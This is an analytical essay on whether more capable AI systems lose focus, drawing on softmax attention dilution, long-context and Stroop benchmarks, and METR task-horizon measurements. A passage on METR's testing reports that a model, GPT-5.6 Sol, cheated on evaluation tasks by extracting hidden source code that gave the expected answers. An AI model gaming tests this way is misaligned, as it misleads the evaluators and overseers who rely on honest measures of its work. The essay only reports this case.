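The study that best fits the image of the scattered genius is about creativity. People normally learn to ignore things that have turned out not to matter, such as the hum of a refrigerator. Psychologists call this latent inhibition. Carson and colleagues (2003) found less of it in people with notable creative achievements. Having less of it might help creative work. For example, a chemist who still notices an odd residue, after a hundred flasks in which it meant nothing, might be the one who discovers what it is.

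In this study, less filtering went with greater success. But the less creative people were also intelligent, so intelligence is not what set the two groups apart. The result is consistent with the view that weak filtering is a nuisance for most people, but intelligence helps a few of them sort through what gets in. On that view, intelligence makes up for poor filtering and doesn't cause it. Ignoring irrelevant sounds is also different from keeping to a goal, since someone can notice every noise in the building and still finish a novel.

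### One kind of brain, over a narrow range

All of this evidence comes from people far below superhuman intelligence, and most of it from people below exceptional human intelligence. If the 327 people in Burgoyne and colleagues' laboratory had been representative of the general population, about seven would have had an IQ above 130, and probably none would have had one above 145. Even half a million people would include only about 16 with an IQ above 160. If attention began to worsen only at that level, none of the studies described here would detect it.

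According to Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the links between mental abilities weaken as ability rises. Biesmans, van Aken and colleagues (2018), in *Inhibition, shifting and updating in relation to psychometric intelligence across ability groups*, hypothesized that the links between intelligence and executive functions follow this law. If they do, intelligence would become a weaker predictor of attention control toward the top of the range. The correlation would then fall toward zero, but the trade-off claim requires it to become negative.

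Critics of the trade-off claim should also be careful with the human results. The positive correlations may come partly from causes that affect both reasoning and attention, such as a difficult birth, years of poor sleep or lead in the water. A machine's abilities need not share causes in this way, particularly if its builders train it to reason but give it little practice at long tasks.

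## Whether language models lose focus in long or distracting text

Language models cover a much wider range of ability than the people in studies do, from models that run on a laptop to models that need a data center. Researchers can therefore give the same test to far weaker and far stronger systems of broadly similar design.

We can't tell from one bad score whether the trade-off claim holds for these systems. Suppose a model answers questions well after reading ten pages and badly after reading a hundred. If its successor does well at both lengths but badly at a thousand pages, the deficit has moved to longer texts. That is progress, although a user who always gives the model as much text as it can take might not notice. If the successor does well at every length anyone tries, the deficit has shrunk or disappeared. If the trade-off claim is right, a more capable successor's performance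 should drop more at a hundred pages than the old model's did, or it should start to fail at fifty.

### How self-attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Self-attention updates each token's list by mixing in information from the tokens before it. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) set out this calculation for a single attention head. Each of a model's many layers has many heads.

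The head first computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and two more lists, a key and a value, for each token it can draw on. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information relevant to the current token, a key represents the kind of information its token contains, and a value is the information itself. The head multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. The total is the score for that key's token, and a higher score means a better match.

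A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(eᵢ / θ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ / θ)

Here eᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and θ is a setting called the temperature. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results.

For the word "it" in "The soup was hot, so Ana let it cool", an attention head might compute scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the earlier words "soup", "Ana" and "hot". Ignoring the other words and using a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the words' values were the single numbers 10, 0 and 5, the head's output would be their weighted sum, about 7.1.

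"Soup" has the most influence on the result, but the other two words still have some, because softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, however irrelevant it is.

### Why the weights thin out in long text

Because the weights add up to 1, every irrelevant token takes a little weight from the relevant one. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points more than each of the others, which all score the same. At a temperature of 1, its weight among n tokens is

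e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

| Number of tokens | Weight on the relevant token | Score advantage needed to keep 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 12.3 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 16.9 |

As the text gets longer, an attention head that gives the relevant token the same score advantage goes from putting almost all its weight on that token to putting almost none on it. But the advantage needed to prevent this grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 points, so even a billion tokens would require an advantage of only 23.8.

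Veličković and colleagues prove that a transformer can't keep increasing the advantage forever. A model has a fixed vocabulary, and its scores stay within fixed limits however long the text is. If δ is the largest gap between any two scores, no token can have a weight above

e^(δ/θ) / n

which falls toward zero as n grows. They also prove that this eventually makes the model get some inputs wrong. To illustrate the effect, they trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set, using sets of up to 16 items. On sets of that size, the head put its weight cleanly on the largest item. As they repeatedly doubled the size of the set, the weights spread out until they were nearly even.

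The theorem doesn't imply that current models are close to failing. Veličković and colleagues gave a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two Google models, Gemma 2B and the larger Gemma 7B. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 across the smaller model's heads and 5.8 across the larger one's. By the formula, a head with an average gap can put at most about 8% of its weight on any one token in the file. But the widest gap was 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger one. If a head could keep a gap of 32.7 between the relevant token and all the others, it could put 96% of its weight on that token even in a text of more than six trillion tokens.

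So the larger model had the sharper best head, the opposite of what we would expect from the trade-off claim, though two models are too few to show a trend. The theorem is about the length of the text, and it gives a precise form of the weak claim for one kind of machine. It doesn't imply that a more intelligent model would spread its attention weights more thinly over the same text.

The relevant token can also lose weight in a text as short as ten words. If a second token scores just as high, neither can have more than half the weight, however far both score above the rest of the text. Long texts tend to contain more of these competing tokens, so a model may fail on long texts even if it has solved the problem of dilution.

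### Ways to keep attention sharp

Lowering the temperature sharpens the attention weights. At zero, the head gives all its weight to the token with the highest score. Veličković and colleagues report that training large models this way tends not to work well, and that switching a trained model to zero makes it less accurate, because the wrong token sometimes has the highest score. They propose what they describe as an ad hoc fix, an adaptive temperature that sharpens the weights while the model is running without reaching zero.

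A length-scaled softmax multiplies the scores by a number that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. If that number is 1 for a thousand tokens, it is 2 for a million. In the example above, the relevant token's advantage of 10 becomes 20, so it gets 99.8% of the weight instead of 2%. But if a wrong token has the highest score, this method increases its advantage too.

Sparse attention lets a head attend to only some of the tokens. If it attends to a thousand out of a million, a score advantage of 10 again gives the relevant token 96% of the attention, as long as that token is among the thousand. A simple rule, such as keeping only the most recent tokens, will miss anything important at the start of a long text. A more sophisticated rule has to select the relevant tokens before the head weighs them, which moves part of the problem to an earlier step.

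A head that spreads its weights over a long text is less precise, but small errors in its scores also matter less. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) shows that the same expression, e^δ divided by the length, caps both the largest weight and how much the weights can change when the scores change slightly.

Dilution comes from a formula that engineers chose and can replace. Anyone defending the strong claim would need to show that every replacement has an equally bad problem.

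### Finding a passage that shares no words with the question

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* that the language models of the time used information best when it came at the start or end of a long input, and often missed it in the middle. In many later tests, a model has to answer a question about one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long irrelevant text. The model can often find the needle just by matching words from the question.

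NoLiMa, a test that Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes this shortcut. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To pick out that sentence among thousands, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small open Qwen models, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on this test and on a more conventional question-answering task.

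| Length in tokens | NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa, Qwen3-4B | Question answering, Qwen2.5-7B | Question answering, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 36.7% | 30.6% | 86.4% | 85.2% |
| 8,000 | 32.9% | 19.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| 16,000 | 27.2% | 10.3% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| 32,000 | 17.2% | 4.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

On the conventional task, both models lose about ten points between the shortest and longest texts. On NoLiMa, the larger model loses about half its score and the smaller one loses almost nine-tenths. Longer text therefore seems to hurt performance much more when the model can't rely on matching words.

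Attention explains only part of this. Both models do badly on NoLiMa even at 4,000 tokens, perhaps because they lack facts the questions depend on, such as the location of an opera house. But *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* also tests a change to the way a model encodes the position of each token, which raises the larger model's score from 36.7% to 56.5% on the shortest texts and from 17.2% to 29.1% on the longest. This change presumably doesn't add any facts to the model. If so, the model already had the facts to answer many of the questions it got wrong, and it failed because it didn't use the right sentence. The same change helped the smaller model less, and it reached only 8.3% on the longest texts.

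The model that was better at the start also saw its performance fall less as the text grew, contrary to the trade-off claim. This is weak evidence, because the two models are small and come from different generations. The smaller model is the newer one, so newer models don't automatically do better on this test either.

A model can score low on NoLiMa because it missed the needle or because it found the needle and then reasoned badly. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) separates these causes by extending the test to texts of up to a million characters and requiring the model to cite the sentence it relied on. In one version, the text also contains a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, which shows whether the model follows the text or falls back on what it learned in training. The main problem, as the title indicates, is retrieval. But according to *Context Length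 Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), long text does harm even when a model has found what it needs. Both could be true. A person may have trouble finding the right clause in a 300-page contract and, after finding it, may also be more likely to misread it than if it had been on a single sheet.

### The Stroop study and its limits

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025, *Supplementary Materials*) first posted the abstract of their Stroop study in January 2025, more than a year before the journal published it. Their main results are for two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed each model pictures containing one to forty items and asked it either to read the words or to name their colors. The items were color words in matching ink, mismatched ink or a mixture of both, neutral office words, or strings of the letter X.

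GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on five mismatched words to 57% on ten, 22% on twenty and 15% on forty. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored 76% on twenty words but only 24% on forty, while people stay at around 95% in tests that last up to an hour. The models did worse on mixed lists, where their accuracy on the mismatched words fell to nearly zero. That probably explains why Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower scores for forty words (1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude).

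On his Bluesky account, suketupatel.bsky.social (2025), Patel reported that the models scored 100% on strings of X, which contain no word to read, but only 57–75% on mismatched words. These figures seem to be for lists of ten. At that length, the models could see the colors, so their errors came from the words. Even office words, which have nothing to do with color, lowered accuracy to 75%. According to the study's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, accuracy on matching words remained excellent as the lists grew. This is a weaker control than the strings of X, because a model can answer correctly by reading the word "red" instead of looking at its red ink.

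Models can make mistakes on the Stroop task even when they recognize it. Patel and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of ten color words in mismatched colors, with no instructions. It recognized the task and tried to pair each word with its color, but got only seven of the ten right, according to PNAS Nexus.

The abstract concludes that transformer attention is "fundamentally limited" in its capacity to resolve conflicts over long stretches of text or images. Patel reasons that a transformer has no separate mechanism that can put a rule first and suppress a habit that conflicts with it. Self-attention can only give the habit less weight. This is a reasonable hypothesis about why the models failed, but results from two models can't show that every transformer must fail. Dilution doesn't prove it either, because the models read the same forty words almost perfectly. Patel told Dolan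 that he isn't claiming language models can't do the task, and that they could probably handle longer lists with more training data. He thinks they would then have learned only this task, not a general form of control.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements. The weakness therefore lasted through at least one generation of much more capable models, which is evidence against the idea that general progress will quickly remove it. But the trade-off claim would require the weakness to get worse, and it didn't. The follow-up is also a year old.

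GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can also write a short program that names the colors, and it then makes no mistakes. Patel says this avoids the test, just as a person could cheat by blurring their vision until the words are unreadable. He is right if the aim is to measure how well a mind suppresses a habit. But a reliable workaround would help a superhuman mind nearly as much as better focus would, provided the mind remembers to use it. Patel found some of the models inconsistent about this, and a mind that often forgets to use its workarounds still has an attention deficit.

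### Whether larger models resist distraction better

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of weaker and stronger models. It gave 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. In its version of the Stroop task, the model reads a word with a written label for the word's color and has to give the label.

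When the word and color matched, people got 98% right and the models averaged 93%. When they conflicted, people's accuracy fell by 5 percentage points to 93%, while the models' fell by 37 points to 56%. The models answered with the word itself in 38% of the conflicting cases, compared with 4% for people.

The models varied widely around that average. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess was only about 9 points, and five resisted the word at least as well as people do. On this test, the deficit shrinks as models grow. This is good evidence against the trade-off claim, at least over this range of sizes. But the study didn't include the leading commercial models, and the models answered one item at a time, so it doesn't show whether large models would also cope with forty words at once.

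Results on the flanker task, where the model has to report the central symbol and ignore its neighbors, may show a similar improvement. de Langis and colleagues found that every model they tested was nearly perfect on strings whose letters all matched but got only 40–60% right when the middle letter differed from the rest, compared with about 93–96% for people. A year later, Hou and colleagues found in *CogBattery* that models showed only slightly more interference than people, a difference that could be due to chance. But their test used arrows instead of letters, so the newer models may just have had an easier task.

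The wording of an instruction can also matter. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave eleven models new definitions for familiar words and measured how strongly the usual meanings interfered. The interference score averaged 3.15 when the prompt presented the new meaning as the rule of a game and 1.75 when the prompt resembled a technical document. Arbitrary new meanings also caused much more interference than opposite meanings did. A model may therefore look much more distractible with one prompt than with another, which is a reason for caution when comparing scores from different studies.

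### Interference from earlier items

Someone who has just changed their password may keep typing the old one. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which earlier information gets in the way of newer information. According to the full title of *Unable to Forget* (2025), this interference reveals limits on language models' working memory "beyond context length".

The softmax formula shows why a larger context window might not help. Suppose an email thread gives ten different times for the same meeting, and only the last is correct. If an attention head scores all ten equally, the correct one gets at most a tenth of the weight, however long the thread is. If the head scores the last one 3 points higher than the others, its share can rise to 69%. To score it higher, the head needs information about which time is the latest, which a larger context window doesn't provide.

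The n-back task is a similar test. In the 2-back version, a model sees a series of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at a different distance. In the human data that Hou and colleagues used, people said "match" 37 percentage points more often for true matches than for lures. For the models, the difference was only 5 points.

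The models also said "match" for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people, and this gap remained among the larger models. Interference can't easily explain these errors, because an ordinary letter has no misleading match nearby. The letters also stayed visible throughout, so the models didn't have to remember them. Earlier research cited by Hou and colleagues found that models can fail this task because they misunderstand it, which wouldn't count as an attention deficit.

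Three of the 54 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and they were the only ones that separated true matches from lures better than people do. They had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in the study. So writing out the reasoning seems to have helped more than size did with this kind of confusion.

Reversing a series of digits is a simpler test of whether a model can manipulate information it can already see. In *CogBattery*, models repeated nine digits in order correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. But they reversed three digits correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. De Langis and colleagues found that larger models could reverse longer series than smaller ones, so this weakness, at least, seems to shrink as models grow.

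### When more thinking makes answers worse

Many recent models, including the three that did well with lures, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This usually helps, but it also gives them more chances to make mistakes. Suppose someone tells a model that a room has two chairs, gives the price of the carpet, and asks how many chairs there are. The model will probably say two if it answers at once, but if it writes three pages of reasoning first, it may start trying to use the carpet price in its answer.

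Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. Models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the researchers built five main tasks designed to bring out a decline. They counted a drop in accuracy only if it was larger than 2% and too clear to be noise. The results show that longer reasoning can make models less accurate, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the tasks to produce it.

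*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tests the role of distraction more directly. The researchers had models answer each question five times, sorted the answers by length, and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without distractors, longer reasoning went with better answers on two benchmarks and worse answers on two others. When the researchers added misleading material, the models wrote more, and longer reasoning went with worse answers on every benchmark and for every model tested.

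This result comes closest to supporting the trade-off claim, because these models depend on reasoning for much of their ability. But comparing long and short answers doesn't show that the length caused the errors. A model that relies on an irrelevant fact early on may need many more steps to reach an answer, and the answer will probably be wrong. In that case, the early mistake would explain both the length and the wrong answer. Telling a model in advance how long to think would be a better test.

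Thinking for longer is also different from being more intelligent. A person doesn't become more intelligent by spending an hour on a trick question instead of a minute. Gema and colleagues found evidence that this distinction matters for machines too. They had models reason at greater length about tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and accuracy hardly fell. They suggest that being larger and thinking for too long lead models to make different mistakes.

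The contest's tasks show that larger models can do worse at some things. But the harm from too much thinking looks more like a failure to stop at the right time, the problem Russell and Wefald's metareasoning addresses. Stronger models should suffer less from this problem if they are better at stopping, but if they are worse at it, that would strongly support the trade-off claim. Researchers could test this by giving weaker and stronger models the same distracting questions with several fixed amounts of reasoning, and checking which models lose more accuracy as the amount increases.

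## Whether AI systems stay on task for hours and days

Dearborn's complaint that language models "have ADHD" is more about long jobs than long texts. A model knows more about medicine, tax law and programming than any one person, but in his December 2025 essay Dearborn argued that models can't hold a goal until they have completed it. If he is right, teaching them more facts won't help much. For example, a model moving a firm's accounts to new software might know the tax rules and both programs but stop after converting March's records, or spend the rest of the session renaming columns.

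Two weeks later, Dearborn wrote that he had underrated Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model. The correction doesn't refute his argument, but it shows how quickly such judgments go out of date. His argument also differs from the trade-off claim, because he says that models have too little of one ability but doesn't say that their other abilities caused the shortage.

### Failing without losing focus

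An agent can fail at long tasks even if it is as careful at the last step as at the first. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps, H, that an agent can complete with a chance of success s:

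H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

So failure at long tasks isn't enough to show an attention deficit. The same arithmetic can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a score on a short test, but it makes the longest task a system can manage ten times as long.

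Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". But real agents can often recover from mistakes. When a program doesn't run, for example, the agent can read the error message and try again. An agent that is 99% accurate per step and fixes nine of every ten mistakes does as well as one that is 99.9% accurate and fixes none. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributes the growing length of the tasks that agents can do mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

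### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly separates focus from skill. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The list contained all the knowledge the model needed, and the researchers did the planning by choosing the words.

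The researchers tested open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. The best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If it had stayed 99% accurate on every turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, but the models became less accurate as they went on.

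To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers. When they made all those answers correct, the models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so some of the decline came from the length of the text. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy on turn 100 fell further, and the more they inserted, the further it fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns largely by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

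Larger models overcame the problem of length but not self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning increased with model size. A defender of the trade-off claim could cite this result, because it is a way in which stronger models go astray more easily.

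But within each family, the larger models still kept the total correct for more turns, presumably because they made fewer mistakes to copy. Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that didn't reason, deleting the earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. So self-conditioning seems to depend on how developers train and run a model, and greater capability doesn't make it inevitable.

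Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers measured how many words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could add up no more than six. Among models that reasoned, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. In *Lost in the Noise*, longer reasoning went with worse answers when the text contained misleading material, but a list of numbers contains none.

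None of these models is newer than 2025. Sinha and colleagues also caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world. Their experiment includes no interruptions or distractions.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent can keep a simulated vending machine business going. Each part of the job, such as ordering stock, is easy. The test follows up a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that clever models might not yet be digital co-workers because they lack long-term coherence. Agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs, as we would expect from Dearborn's description. But the result dates from February 2025, and the models tested were much weaker than today's.

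Vending-Bench 2, a successor to Vending-Bench, lasts a simulated year. *AutoVend* (2026) describes similar tests in which agents run online shops or a supermarket. These tests score agents mainly by how well the business does financially, and *AutoVend* notes that a final result alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. For example, an agent may end up with 200 unsold cans of cola because it forgot its last order, which is an attention problem, or because it wrongly expected a hot week, which is a forecasting error. An early mistake can also keep costing money for months, so profits may decline even if the agent is as attentive in December as it was in January.

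### Measuring tasks by human time

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. It pays them to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 80%.

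METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Working for a long time doesn't necessarily show that an agent has a long horizon, either. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours to build an app like Slack, the office messaging service. That is impressive persistence, but we can't tell from it how long a person would have taken to build the same app.

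The horizon partly measures the ability to keep to a goal. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. But METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, so the horizon doesn't measure how often people lose track of the task.

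Agents have improved quickly by this measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In its 2025 paper, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months.

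If greater capability came with a severe loss of focus, time horizons should have started to shrink, and they haven't. There could still be a milder loss that gains in skill have more than offset.

The latest estimates are very uncertain. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some longer ones that it mostly fails. Success on one more of the five longest tasks raises the pass rate on them by 20 points. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David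 Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The Decoder reports that its time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The model seems to have kept working toward a high score when its instructions were to solve the task, so it isn't distractible in the ordinary sense.

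METR published its next round of results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. A model could fail at this because it judges poorly what makes a good test, even if it never forgets the task.

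### Why 80% success is so much harder than 50%

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of METR's results, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. This is compounding error with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success on a task of length t is then e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate, and the two horizons always have the same ratio:

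80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Reported values for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon range from 3 hours 6 minutes to 4 hours. The higher value comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where Naam reads it from METR's chart.

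| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h | 3 h 6 min to 4 h |

Attention that faded during a task would bring the two horizons closer together, so it wouldn't explain the shortfall. If an agent became more likely to fail the longer it worked, it would seldom fail early on but would fail often later, and its success rate would fall from 80% to 50% over a relatively short stretch. For example, if the failure rate rose in proportion to the time already spent, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be the square root of 0.32, or about 0.57. Opus 4.5 would then have had an 80% horizon of 2 hours 44 minutes.

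Differences between tasks explain the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons better. Suppose that 16% of tasks at every length require something the agent can't do, and that it fails at a constant rate λ on the rest. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then 0.84 × e^(−λt). Because it fails 16% of even the shortest tasks, success falls to 80% once length adds four more points of failure. The 80% horizon is then about 0.094 times the 50% horizon, or 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. The fit is this good only if the share is close to 16%, and METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026 that may have changed the ratio. Still, the example shows that the whole gap could arise without the agent's focus fading.

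METR's repeated attempts also suggest that success depends more on the task than on random lapses. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have turned out the same way all six times. But consistent failure doesn't rule out an attention deficit, because a particular task might cause a lapse every time, perhaps by burying a crucial instruction under pages of error messages.

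Mythos Preview's results count against the idea that models are becoming more brilliant without becoming more dependable. Its 80% horizon was at least six times as long as that of Opus 4.5, which METR had measured a few months earlier. A defender of Dearborn could have cited Opus 4.5 in support of the idea, because its 50% horizon was the longest yet while its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'.

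### What happens in real work

METR's tasks are more orderly than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes them as unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and mistakes are penalized in very few. An agent working undisturbed towards a clearly defined result can keep to its goal more easily than an office worker whose client keeps changing the brief.

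Agents can nevertheless carry out very large projects under supervision. In one case, they ported Bun, a 535,496-line program for running JavaScript code, in 11 days with one engineer in charge. Porting suits agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do and the work divides into many pieces. The engineer could also keep track of the overall goal while the agents worked on the parts.

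OpenAI's researchers give their agents more varied work. In September 2026, the company reported that over half of the 4–8 hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human help. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarizes new figures the company published in November. Agents independently completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

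If agents failed at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 46% would become 21%. The reported 35% is well above that, and the March figures show the same pattern. Longer tasks were harder, but less so than we would expect if the agents were steadily losing track of the task. However, OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents only the more manageable long tasks, and the company warns that the mix of tasks may have changed over time.

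Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of other models, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run models. Monitoring had the highest success rate the article reports for any type of work, even though people's vigilance declines in this sort of job and a distractible agent should find it especially hard.

Naam reaches a much less favorable conclusion from company data. By his calculations, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The figure for OpenAI already includes an allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. He may be right about how useful agents are, but an agent has little time to lose sight of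 a goal in nine minutes, so failures on such short tasks probably don't come from a lack of stamina.

People still manage the longest goals at AI companies. METR investigated research at Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Human control doesn't prove that the models would lose focus if left alone, because safety and the need for human judgment are also reasons to keep people in charge.

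### Notes, summaries and subagents

Developers use several methods to help agents with long tasks. An agent can keep notes in a file, such as a list of what it has finished and what remains, and reread them later. With retrieval, it searches a store of documents or past messages and copies only the relevant passages into its context window. When the window gets crowded, compaction replaces its older contents with a summary. An agent can also give part of the job to a subagent, a separate run of a model that works in its own context window and sends back a short result.

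All of these limit how much text the model processes at once, which reduces the dilution of its attention weights. Compaction and subagents can also remove old mistakes that a model might otherwise imitate. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns made models more accurate, which is direct evidence that this can work.

But someone or something has to decide what to keep. If each compaction has a 95% chance of preserving an important instruction, the instruction has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 compactions. A simple program can prevent that loss by copying the user's original instructions word for word into every new context, but it can't do the same for something the agent discovered and didn't recognize as important. Retrieval has a similar weakness, because an agent that has forgotten a warning may not think to search for it.

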